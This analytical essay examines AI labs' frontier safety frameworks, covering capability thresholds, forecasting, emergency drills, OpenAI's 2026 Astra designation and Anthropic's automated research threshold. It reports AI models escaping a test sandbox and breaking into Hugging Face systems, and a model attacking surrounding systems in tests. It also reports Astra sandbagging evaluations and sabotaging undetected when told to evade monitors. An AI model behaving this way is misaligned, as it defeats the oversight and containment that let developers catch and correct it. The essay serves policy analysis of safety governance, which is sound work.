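At each full assessment, staff still made informal forecasts for the period up to the next one. Anthropic said it would try to improve these estimates "so that they can be relied upon for risk judgments", which suggests that they were not yet reliable enough for that use. If a model was only just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step.

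### The assumption of gradual progress

Buffers and testing intervals help only if dangerous abilities arrive gradually. A lab that tests at every fourfold increase assumes that nothing drastic happens between tests. Google DeepMind states this assumption in its technical safety paper and calls it "approximate continuity". It expects AI capabilities to improve fairly smoothly as computation, research effort and data increase.

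There is good evidence that AI progress is generally smooth. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reviews research by Kaplan and colleagues (2020), who found that language models' prediction error fell along a smooth curve across six orders of magnitude, and by Owen (2024), who found that average performance across many benchmarks is fairly predictable from the computation used in training.

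A capability threshold, however, concerns one particular ability, which can improve suddenly even while averages rise smoothly. Suppose a model has to get all ten steps of a task right. At 80 per cent reliability per step, it completes the task about 11 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent, about 60 per cent of the time. A test that scored only the finished task would show a sudden jump, even though progress on each step was modest. Many threat models, including the one for novel weapons, similarly require success at every stage. This is a reason to test the separate stages as well as the whole, because the stages give earlier warning.

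Google DeepMind's assumption also concerns inputs, not calendar time. If AI systems take over much of the research, those inputs could grow much faster. The paper anticipates a period of faster progress than today's, in which people have to make decisions quickly. A lab could then have only weeks to respond, even if abilities rise smoothly with computation.

New training methods can also distort the calculation. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, which let it release better models more often. Staff who tracked only training compute would have underestimated such models. Effective compute should in principle include the gain, but only once someone measures the new method's effect. OpenAI's 2023 rule about major breakthroughs had the same weakness, because staff had to recognise a breakthrough before it could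 prompt a test.

A finished model can also become more dangerous without further training if people get better at elicitation, which means drawing out its full ability. For this reason, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound. Running a model with more computation can also improve its performance. Jones (2021), another study in Google DeepMind's review, found that game-playing programs with less training could play just as well if they searched for longer during play. If the same holds for a dangerous task, a wealthy attacker might be able to use the current model to do things the lab doesn't expect until the next one.

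Anthropic informally guessed that gains after pretraining are threefold a year, which is about 1.7-fold over six months. A sixfold buffer easily covers that, but the 1.5-fold buffer remaining in the worst case does not. The guess is for the years up to early 2024, before the reasoning advances OpenAI described, so it may be too low for later models.

Labs also train models in discrete sizes, so if the next model uses ten times the effective compute of the last, there is no finished model in between to test. Partly trained versions are a poor substitute. Anthropic warned in 2023 that they may lack fine-tuning and that their performance may not rise in proportion to the compute used.

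Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023), wrote that the biggest danger in OpenAI's first framework was that it might fail to anticipate what was coming "in exactly the most dangerous situations where something discontinuous happens". He was right about the weakness, and a larger buffer only partly deals with it, because nobody knows how large a jump to allow for. A lab can protect itself better by having safeguards ready before its tests show they are needed, though it may then spend money on a danger that arrives years later or never.

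### Forecasting duties in the current policies

Most of the numerical rules are gone. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, sets no testing interval in effective compute and requires no forecast before a training run. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule, with extra analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These reports and analyses mainly cover existing models. The clearest use of prediction is in the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic can treat as crossed if it observes "or expect[s]" a doubled rate of AI progress and the other conditions hold. Some of Anthropic's promises about competitors also depend on who will "soon" have a highly capable model.

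OpenAI kept more of its forecast-based rules. Its April 2025 framework has no doubling rule and ties most testing to deployment, but if a system appears likely to cross a threshold, staff must start work on safeguards before any formal finding that it has. If forecasts and threat models suggest a severe risk during development, OpenAI must assess a version of the unfinished model. Models that are only forecast to reach the Critical level also need the safeguards that level requires during development.

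One of OpenAI's indicators, however, measures acceleration that has already happened. A model counts as Critical for self-improvement if it has cut the time needed for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024, sustained for several months. The 2026 forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that about three years of progress could accumulate before this indicator was met. That figure is right if "several" means about seven months, since seven months at five times the 2024 pace would produce 35 months' worth of progress. OpenAI also has a leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, which could give an earlier warning if staff recognised such an agent in time.

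Google DeepMind has kept the safety buffer but does not specify its size. Its staff set "alert thresholds" slightly below each critical capability level to warn them if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, from February 2025, also included a plan to evaluate models that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities over earlier ones. Under version 3.1, the company may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds if progress is too fast for the buffer.

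It may also adjust them after an alarm if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. A rule like this is necessary because cautious tests will produce false alarms, but a lab under pressure could use it to avoid acting on a real one. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed a similar correction but required training to stay paused until the board had approved the change.

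None of the three labs promises in these policies to publish a date or probability for reaching its next threshold, and the timeline estimates that the EU Code requires need not be public either. The lead time each lab expects is therefore unknown. The gap between evidence and decision can be short. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, within days of test results pointing to Critical abilities in Astra, the company concluded that it could not rule them out.

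## Rehearsed emergencies and a real one at OpenAI

A lab that has only days to respond to a test result needs staff who already know whom to call, what to switch off and who can overrule them. OpenAI promised in 2023 to practise for such emergencies but dropped this as a priority in 2025. In August 2026 it faced an emergency similar to one described in its first framework.

### The promise of drills

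In December 2023 OpenAI wrote that safety drills would help it build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies. Staff would work out the right default responses to some foreseeable scenarios, then practise them. The Safety Advisory Group would call for drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year, and the Preparedness team would manage them.

OpenAI also wanted the drills to show how its response would hold up against "the pressures of our business or our culture". This is a frank admission that people who know the right answer may still not act on it. Organizers could test this in a realistic drill by telling participants that a launch is a week away and a competitor has just released a better model, then giving them an ambiguous test result to see what they do.

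The drills had a weakness from the start because they went through OpenAI's standard decision process, in which the chair of the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides and the board can overrule. This gave the main say over the drills to the executives whose response to commercial pressure most needed testing. Those executives could also make safety decisions without the advisory group. Mowshowitz wanted four separate groups to have to approve a risky deployment, each with a "big red button" to halt things in an emergency. He cited the failed Challenger launch, where engineers could advise but had no veto. A drill might show that OpenAI's safety staff would be overruled in a similar dispute, but it would not give them the power to prevent that.

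In April 2025 OpenAI listed "Deprioritize safety drills" tenth among twelve key changes to the framework. It said it was moving to "a more durable approach" of continuously red-teaming its safeguards (attacking them to find weaknesses) and assessing how well they work. This is probably the better way to find flaws in a filter, and a yearly drill can easily become a formality. But red-teaming doesn't test how staff behave under pressure, and OpenAI named no replacement for that part of the drills.

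It is unknown whether OpenAI held any drills in the sixteen months between the two texts, or what any such drills showed. In the 2023 framework, OpenAI promised its board and staff access to drill records, with redactions, but did not promise to publish them.

OpenAI has kept some of its emergency procedures. Both versions of the framework have a fast track for urgent reports to the Safety Advisory Group. By May 2026 OpenAI also had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, with procedures for judging how serious an incident is, alerting the right teams, containing the damage and reporting to the authorities. Its public description of the plan does not mention rehearsals. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team that was to manage the drills, while OpenAI maintains that the team remains.

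Anthropic made a comparable promise in its October 2024 policy and retained it in the 2025 versions. It said it would prepare procedures for particular incidents and run exercises to check that it was ready for them. The incidents included a pause in training after a model reached a capability threshold, a security breach involving model weights, and a severe jailbreak of a released model. The promise was more concrete than OpenAI's because it named the emergencies, but Anthropic did not specify how often it would run the exercises or commit to publishing the results.

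Outside the labs, researchers have run tabletop games about AI for years. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and companies that are developing increasingly capable AI. In 2024, its facilitators reviewed 43 games held over four years. They reported that races between players were destabilising, that players often reached international agreements but struggled to keep them robust, and that unexpected crises could change the course of a game. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. Such games can show how people bargain when they think a rival is close behind, but they are weak evidence about real labs, because a player who pauses loses no revenue and the published lessons rest largely on what facilitators remember. OpenAI cites neither set of games in its Preparedness Framework.

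### The emergency OpenAI imagined

OpenAI ended its 2023 framework with two example scenarios. In the first, the Preparedness team's monthly report raises a newly trained model's persuasion risk rating to high. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group accepts the evidence. OpenAI withholds the model and protects it against likely thieves, including foreign disinformation groups. Leadership agrees with the plan and the board does not overrule it. Safeguards then reduce the risk to medium, an outside audit confirms this, and OpenAI approves the release.

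The second scenario is the cybersecurity forecast described earlier, made with six months' notice. The Preparedness team asks for the fast track, and the board does not overrule the decision to stop development. Staff keep testing every month until they conclude that safeguards have brought the risk back to High. An outside audit must validate that conclusion before any development that would take the model over the Critical threshold. In both scenarios, OpenAI requires the audit only "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

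These examples explain a procedure clearly, which was presumably their purpose, but they are very easy rehearsals. The evidence convinces everyone, and the safeguards work. Nobody calls the test unfair, no competitor releases anything, and no customer is waiting. OpenAI had written one page earlier that it needed to test itself against business pressure, yet neither scenario includes any.

Both scenarios also treat testing as harmless. Staff measure the model and learn something about it, and the model stays where they put it.

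### August 2026

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models taking internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says that Astra, the unreleased model that would soon approach the Critical level, was not involved. The company had to deal with the break-in and Astra's approach to the Critical level at the same time, and the two responses are easy to confuse.

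| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Immediately after the July incident | Paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access |
| After the incident, exact dates not given | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, and paused Astra work that fell below a new security standard |
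| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause, kept its largest planned training run on hold and promised to change its framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The training OpenAI paused was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns.

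OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes this pause to the Hugging Face incident and the need to harden the company's training infrastructure, rather than to the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had shown how urgent they were. The framework's effect is clearer in the measures of 7 August, when OpenAI paused some of the work on Astra and began to monitor every use of the model with tools.

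The 2023 scenario gave OpenAI six months' notice of a model that was still in training. In August 2026, OpenAI already had a working model and was looking at test results from "the past few days". It concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level and told the public the next day. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI deserves credit here for acting because it could not exclude a danger, when a less careful company might have waited weeks for proof.

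The release came 27 days after that announcement, whereas Anthropic took seven months to put its filters into service. But OpenAI already had safeguards to build on. It had released its first model treated as High in cybersecurity in February and had strengthened its safeguards with each launch since then.

The February date suggests that OpenAI had some warning. A model at the level just below Critical arrived about six months before August, the same notice as in the 2023 scenario. OpenAI had used an early warning well once before. In June 2025, while its models were still approaching the High level for biology, it set out the safeguards it was preparing. In cybersecurity, it improved its safeguards but did not publish what they would have to achieve at the Critical level. It is not known whether its staff had privately forecast that level for the summer of 2026.

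OpenAI had also foreseen something close to the July incident. In its 2025 explanation of the High cyber threshold, OpenAI warned about models that had this level of cyber capability and could work for long periods without human direction. If such a model could get past sandboxes or monitoring, OpenAI might lose its ability "to track and mitigate all other risks". Fifteen months later, OpenAI's controls failed to stop its models from breaking out of a test environment.

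The framework's approach to testing adds to this danger. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses, and give it the best available tools, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. This is a sound way to measure an ability, but it means a model may be at its least restrained while staff are testing it. The 2023 scenarios left out this possibility.

After the incident, OpenAI's staff reviewed their research workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. A drill that began with an escaped model might have let them make many of those decisions in advance. This is an inference, and a company that held one drill a year could easily have chosen a different emergency.

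The public record of August gives less detail about how decisions were made than OpenAI's 2023 scenario does. The scenario shows which body accepts the evidence, which approves the safeguards and which could have overruled those decisions. OpenAI's announcements about Astra refer to "expert assessments" and "our investigation" but don't describe what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether anyone disagreed. The scenario also ends with an outside audit. On 1 September OpenAI reported external red-teaming and promised more detail in the system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, but it cited no outside audit of its judgement that the safeguards were sufficient.

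### How the Critical threshold changed

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity in either of two ways. The first involves zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers. In 2023 a model with suitable tools had to find such flaws and build working exploits for them "across all software projects", without human help. In 2025 OpenAI changed the quoted phrase to "in many hardened real-world critical systems". The second way, which did not change, is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

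Nobody could ever show that a model met the old version of the first condition, read literally, because there are far too many software projects to test and a single failed attack would disprove the claim. The new version requires fewer but harder targets, so breaking into a thousand neglected hobby projects would not qualify. On balance, OpenAI made the Critical level easier to reach, whereas one would expect a company trying to loosen its rules to make it harder.

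OpenAI did not explain the change or include it in its list of twelve key changes. Its rationale for the threshold still refers to exploits for "all software", but OpenAI now says these "could" lead to catastrophe, rather than "would", as it wrote in 2023. Most of the framework dated from 2023, but the wording that OpenAI applied to Astra was newer.

OpenAI published a summary of its evidence when it designated Astra. The model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits from known flaws. This is weak evidence of an ability to find unknown flaws, and OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training. Staff therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra ran code of its choice on the target far more often than its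 predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and with much less output. It also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Security experts then led tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built an attack that began when the browser opened a single HTML file. The attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, the model combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

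These results are alarming and bear directly on the threshold. OpenAI's summary gives no count of the systems Astra broke into, so whether the results cover "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement. The company also describes the model as working "without a person guiding each step", which is a slightly weaker claim than working without human intervention.

Under the 2023 wording, the same evidence would have fallen far short of the first condition, so OpenAI would have had to rely on the second, which its summary supports less directly. A lab that wanted to delay the designation would have had a reasonable argument. The 2025 revision probably made it easier for OpenAI to designate Astra correctly.

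### The promise to halt

In 2025 OpenAI set the same rule for the Critical threshold in all three of its tracked areas. It would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had described such measures only for the High level and expected to work out the Critical ones later. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the revision, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet figured out its response to Critical capabilities.

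On 7 August OpenAI had not yet found that Astra was Critical, but that is a weak reason to think the promise did not apply. In May 2026 OpenAI wrote that it had treated models as past a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had reached it. Its 2025 framework also required extra safeguards during the development of any model forecast to become Critical.

On 7 August, OpenAI paused the internal activities with Astra that did not meet its stricter security controls, though other work on the model could continue. OpenAI reported that by 18 August some Astra training and evaluations met the new requirements, but a significant number of workloads were still on hold. Safety and alignment work would move to the more secure environments first. The company also wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements in the weeks after the July incident.

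If the promise to "halt further development" means that all development of the model stops until a Critical standard exists, OpenAI broke that promise, because some Astra training continued while its staff were still putting the requirements into effect. A more generous interpretation is that OpenAI specified the standard when it announced the new controls, and any work that met them could then proceed. But under that interpretation, a lab could end a halt on the day it began by writing a standard and declaring that some of its work already complied.

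Even so, the generous interpretation has some merit. A halt is meant to keep staff from developing a dangerous model without adequate protection, and stopping only the unprotected work serves that purpose. OpenAI's first framework similarly exempted "safety-enhancing development" from its limits. OpenAI also accepted substantial burdens, as some research stopped for weeks and monitoring now adds roughly 20 per cent to the computation of the activity it covers. It is probably fairest to say that OpenAI carried out a selective pause instead of the halt it had promised.

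In 2025 OpenAI also wrote that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework" before any model reached the Critical level. It never firmly promised that update, and it did not make it in time. OpenAI announced the rewrite eleven days after it found that it could not rule out the Critical level, then designated and released Astra under the existing text. It had an opportunity in May 2026, when it copied the definition of Critical cyber ability into its Frontier Governance Framework as the highest of three tiers, but that document's section on safety mitigations sets no separate standard for the tier. OpenAI had also committed to reviewing the Preparedness Framework at least once a year, and it is unknown whether a review in the spring of 2026 considered the gap.

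The order matters because OpenAI decided what was good enough for a Critical model while it was preparing to launch one. Its decision may have been correct, but outsiders had no earlier standard to check it against, and providing one was the main advantage of writing rules in advance.

### The safeguards at release

OpenAI said the safeguards had to cover both attacks by people using Astra and unauthorized actions by the model itself. On attacks, it reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some requests still got past the model's refusals, so OpenAI also relies on other safeguards, including classifiers and closer monitoring of risky accounts. It also limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities, at first to a small group of testers.

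For the second danger, staff built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when it could not solve its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but because the test was modelled on that incident, it is better evidence against a repeat of it than against other kinds of incident.

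Two days later, OpenAI reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which people told the model to hide, and that Astra broke security rules less often than its predecessor overall.

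Both points are fair, but in August OpenAI had made monitoring one of its three main protections, with alignment and security, and the monitors rely partly on reading the chain of thought. So Astra needed better oversight than any earlier OpenAI model, and in this respect it was harder to oversee. OpenAI itself disclosed the problem and still considered the safeguards sufficient. If OpenAI had published a Critical standard, readers might have known how much loss of visibility was acceptable.

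By then OpenAI had also resumed work on the next models. On 28 August, four days before it announced that the current version of Astra was Critical, the company restarted the large training run for future versions. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

### What critics made of it

The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* doubted in August that the pause would last and called commercial pressure "the real test". The release less than four weeks later doesn't show whether commercial pressure ended the pause, because OpenAI would also have moved quickly if its safeguards had been nearly ready. Outsiders would need to know whether anyone inside the company asked for more time, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

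Others objected to the scale of the response. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases but that neither was stopping, and that the frontier companies had all settled on the mild word "pacing". Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevent the misaligned behaviour that might make a pause necessary. This was a bold claim, since Axios reported that Anthropic had found evidence that same month that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations.

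Forlini wrote on 18 August that it was difficult to judge the new protections because OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the July incident. She also pointed out that a model's chain of thought does not always reflect its real aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce the chance of models learning to hide their intentions. The results published with Astra make his answer less reassuring but do not refute it, since they show what the model can do when people tell it to hide, not that it hides on its own initiative.

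A watchdog group had already accused OpenAI in February of breaking its commitments by releasing a coding model, an accusation OpenAI rejected (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). If the group was right, the company could face millions of dollars in penalties under the state's new law, so the exact wording of a lab's promises now has legal as well as moral consequences.

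OpenAI's broader reply to its critics has been that it needs a different kind of rule. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in other safety-critical industries. The rule would cover training, the stage for which the 2025 framework had left most of its questions about Critical models open. OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", which may be the rewrite it had promised in August or an addition to it. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its protections from research to public release that includes a section on incident response. OpenAI regards full safety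 cases as an aspiration for now, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict, and until they are possible it has to decide on training runs with less complete arguments.

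## The automated research threshold and its changing definition

The automated research threshold is the level at which AI can replace a lab's researchers or sharply speed up AI progress. Anthropic has redefined it five times since 2023, including three times between February and July 2026. Most thresholds concern one kind of harm, but Anthropic warns that faster AI research could by itself make every other threat on its list develop very quickly. This would also leave less time to build safeguards.

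Lab staff have found the automated research threshold very hard to define, even though they should know more about it than about any other threshold, since they do the work it covers every day.

### From escaped models to junior researchers

The first version was Anthropic's 2023 threshold for self-copying models. Staff tested for it partly with tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. In October 2024, the company demoted that threshold to a checkpoint and added a new threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development. Anthropic said such a model could bring advances too fast for the company to evaluate, and might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields.

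In 2023 the imagined danger was a model that escaped and survived on its own. By May 2025 Anthropic was describing a model that stays at the company, does its research and sabotages it from within.

In March 2025 Anthropic split the new threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the growth of effective compute. The split made sense because a shortage of chips could still hold back a lab that had automated every junior job. It also gave staff something concrete to judge, since they know what junior researchers do.

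That advantage lasted less than a year. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took judgements "more subjective than we would like". When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, the company had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable frontier model. This was a good way to handle the doubt, because Anthropic did much of the work that a crossing would have required without first settling whether one had happened.

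Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the entry-level threshold, which Anthropic had been struggling to stay below. The policy still covered the underlying danger under its separate threshold for sabotage. The timing is documented, but it is an inference that Anthropic made the change because of this difficulty, and a complete rewrite of the policy almost certainly took longer than two weeks.

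### Three definitions in five months

| Version | What would count as crossing |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | A model can copy itself and adapt without human help |
| October 2024 | A model can significantly advance AI development; self-copying becomes a checkpoint |
| March 2025 | Lower level: AI fully automates entry-level AI research. Higher level: AI dramatically accelerates effective scaling |
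| February 2026 | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | AI could replace all research staff, or progress runs at double the rate expected without AI's help |
| July 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed significantly |

In February Anthropic gave what it called a "working operationalization" of the threshold, a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either AI progress or the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic said it had meant the first, and described the revision as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy.

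In the April revision, Anthropic went beyond clarifying the threshold and added the replacement of its research staff as a second way to cross it. It also changed the baseline from progress over a past period, which staff can estimate at least roughly from records, to the progress to be expected "in the absence of significant AI contributions". Nobody can observe what that progress would have been in 2026, because AI assistants are already in use. Anthropic acknowledges "some substantive changes" to the threshold more openly in the policy's changelog than in the announcement.

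### The test as it stands

Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic will consider the threshold crossed if it determines that either of two things is true.

1. **Replacement.** Its models could fully substitute for its entire set of research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
2. **Acceleration.** AI progress has dramatically sped up, for reasons that probably relate to automated AI research.

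The replacement test requires AI to do the work of the entire research staff, but allows it to cost more than they do. If the staff cost a billion dollars a year, AI that did all their work for five billion would pass. Allowing the higher cost is reasonable because the price of running a given model tends to fall. AI that could do the work of nine in ten researchers would not pass, even though a lab that had it would be very different from the labs of 2024.

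The acceleration criterion requires Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities. The new rate must be at least twice both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it saw before AI gave such help, measured over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff, extra chips or a general rise in productivity, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also look likely to produce still greater acceleration, whereas the April definition required only that it "could" do so.

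In Anthropic's example, used earlier for lead times, computation and algorithms each contribute threefold growth in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Progress has doubled when effective compute grows 81-fold in a year, which is as much as it would normally grow in two.

An 18-fold year would therefore fall well short, even though 18 is twice nine, because its rate relative to the baseline is ln(18) / ln(9), or about 1.3. An 81-fold year would also not count if the lab bought enough chips to raise computation 27-fold while algorithms improved at their usual threefold pace, because the extra growth would come from spending.

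The same arithmetic shows how much AI would have to contribute. Suppose AI speeds up work on algorithms but doesn't affect the supply of chips. If algorithmic progress runs at double its usual pace, efficiency rises ninefold in the year, and total growth is three times nine, or 27-fold, which is one and a half times the normal rate. To reach 81-fold with the same chips, algorithmic progress would have to run at triple its usual pace.

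Doubling researchers' productivity would achieve even less. Anthropic notes that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double its rate of progress. Suppose a project consists half of thinking and writing code and half of waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the people twice as fast, the project goes about 1.3 times as fast. If it makes them four times as fast, the project goes 1.6 times as fast. Even if they worked instantly, the pace would only double. Real research is more flexible, since faster staff can run several projects at once or design experiments that waste less computation. But a lab whose researchers have become twice as productive would still be wrong to conclude that its models are improving twice as fast.

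### Faster research without faster progress

Anthropic rewrote the test in July because of a hypothetical case raised in discussion. In that case, AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but something else slows it down, so overall progress stays constant or even declines. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the test.

A hypothetical example shows why the April wording needed changing. Suppose progress had been ninefold a year and a chip shortage would have cut it to threefold, but AI researchers kept it at ninefold. AI would then have doubled the exponential rate of progress, since nine is three squared, and met the first condition of the April test. Yet outside observers would notice no acceleration. The July wording also requires progress to be double the fastest earlier rate, which in this example means 81-fold growth a year.

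Anthropic reasons that if the drag keeps cancelling the boost, the trend will probably continue unchanged. The threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. The company conceded that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The July version describes an intelligence explosion better than the April one does, and it again uses a fixed historical comparison, so the baseline cannot rise as AI takes over more of the work. But it is a weaker trigger for safeguards. The drag might be temporary, and if the chip shortage in the example ended, the lab could go from ninefold to 81-fold growth with little warning. AI systems doing most of a lab's research could also sabotage it even if chips were scarce. Anthropic's separate sabotage threshold covers some of that danger, but several measures are tied to the automated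 research threshold, including outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports. Anthropic also recommends that a lab past this threshold have controls strong enough to stop even its own chief executive from misusing the models.

Anthropic acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter requirements attached, may be sensible. The March 2025 policy had one.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

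OpenAI made AI self-improvement a separate tracked category in April 2025. A model reaches the High level if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. The Critical level is fully automated AI research, indicated by either a superhuman research agent or progress at five times the 2024 pace. OpenAI's example of that faster pace is getting from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks.

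The two companies' upper thresholds are much further apart than they sound. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, Anthropic's doubling of the rate of progress would make that 81-fold, while OpenAI's fivefold speedup would make it about 59,000-fold (nine to the fifth power). The comparison is only illustrative because OpenAI doesn't express its threshold in effective compute. But by this indicator, AI progress could run at more than twice the speed Anthropic would count as dramatic before OpenAI had to call it Critical. The superhuman agent could trigger the Critical level sooner.

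OpenAI's High level is closer to what people can observe at work. It measures how much a model helps researchers, an interpretation Anthropic rejected for its own threshold. This measure works for OpenAI because High is meant as an early milestone, at which self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described the level as reasonably low, noted that it triggers only security controls, and favored having it also trigger safeguards against misalignment inside the company.

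OpenAI relies mainly on tests for this threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes five. OpenAI introduced them with the previous model because one older test had become too easy and another contained problems that were impossible to solve under the test conditions. The test closest to daily research uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05 per cent, equivalent to 32 of the 41, which was below the score OpenAI treats as an indication of High capability.

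The other four tests cover narrower skills. In one, a model gets a single graphics processor and tries to speed up the training of a small language model as much as possible. Astra beat its predecessor on this task, but OpenAI cautioned that it does not show that a model can design and run training at the frontier. Another test gives the model five hours to improve a small open-source model. One of the remaining tests involves low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware, and the other has 72 problems in the style of data science competitions.

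The answer changed eleven weeks later, on 17 November, when OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The card covers two models, and OpenAI rated the stronger one, GPT-6.2 Astra, as High for self-improvement. Astra was the first model at that level that OpenAI had released to the public. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) credited OpenAI with admitting this, but doubted that its extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when they mattered most. It is hard to tell how much of that extra care resulted from the High rating, because Astra was also rated Critical for cybersecurity and needed strict safeguards anyway.

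None of the five tests measures an assistant's effect on every researcher in the company, which is what the High definition describes. Someone therefore has to decide what share of old bugs an assistant must fix to count as roughly equivalent to a capable colleague. OpenAI acknowledges this by using the word "indicative".

### Asking the researchers

Anthropic tried the more direct method of asking its staff. The *Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports a survey of 18 technical employees, most of them among the 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The survey asked how much the model raised their productivity and whether it could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Half reported a gain of at least 100 per cent, which was also the median. The mean was 220 per cent, so a few people must have given very large figures. Two called the model a near-complete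 replacement for an entry-level researcher, with serious caveats, but none thought it had crossed the threshold.

In February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 people whether Claude Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools around it. Five at first answered that it probably would or already had. Some of the five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could manage a week-long task, so Anthropic followed up. Those it spoke to either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The final count was none out of 16. Estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30 to 700 per cent, and the median was again 100.

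The follow-up deserves the most suspicion. The lab questioned only those who said yes, which could lower the count but not raise it. Some of those who said no may also have misunderstood the threshold, by imagining a harder one. The company would also have faced costly new duties if the yes answers had stood. Still, the contradictions were real, and asking people to explain contradictory answers is good practice.

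By April 2026 the answers had shifted slightly. When Anthropic asked 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. The company suspected that these numbers, too, would fall after a clarifying conversation. Staff estimated that they were roughly four times as productive as they would be without AI.

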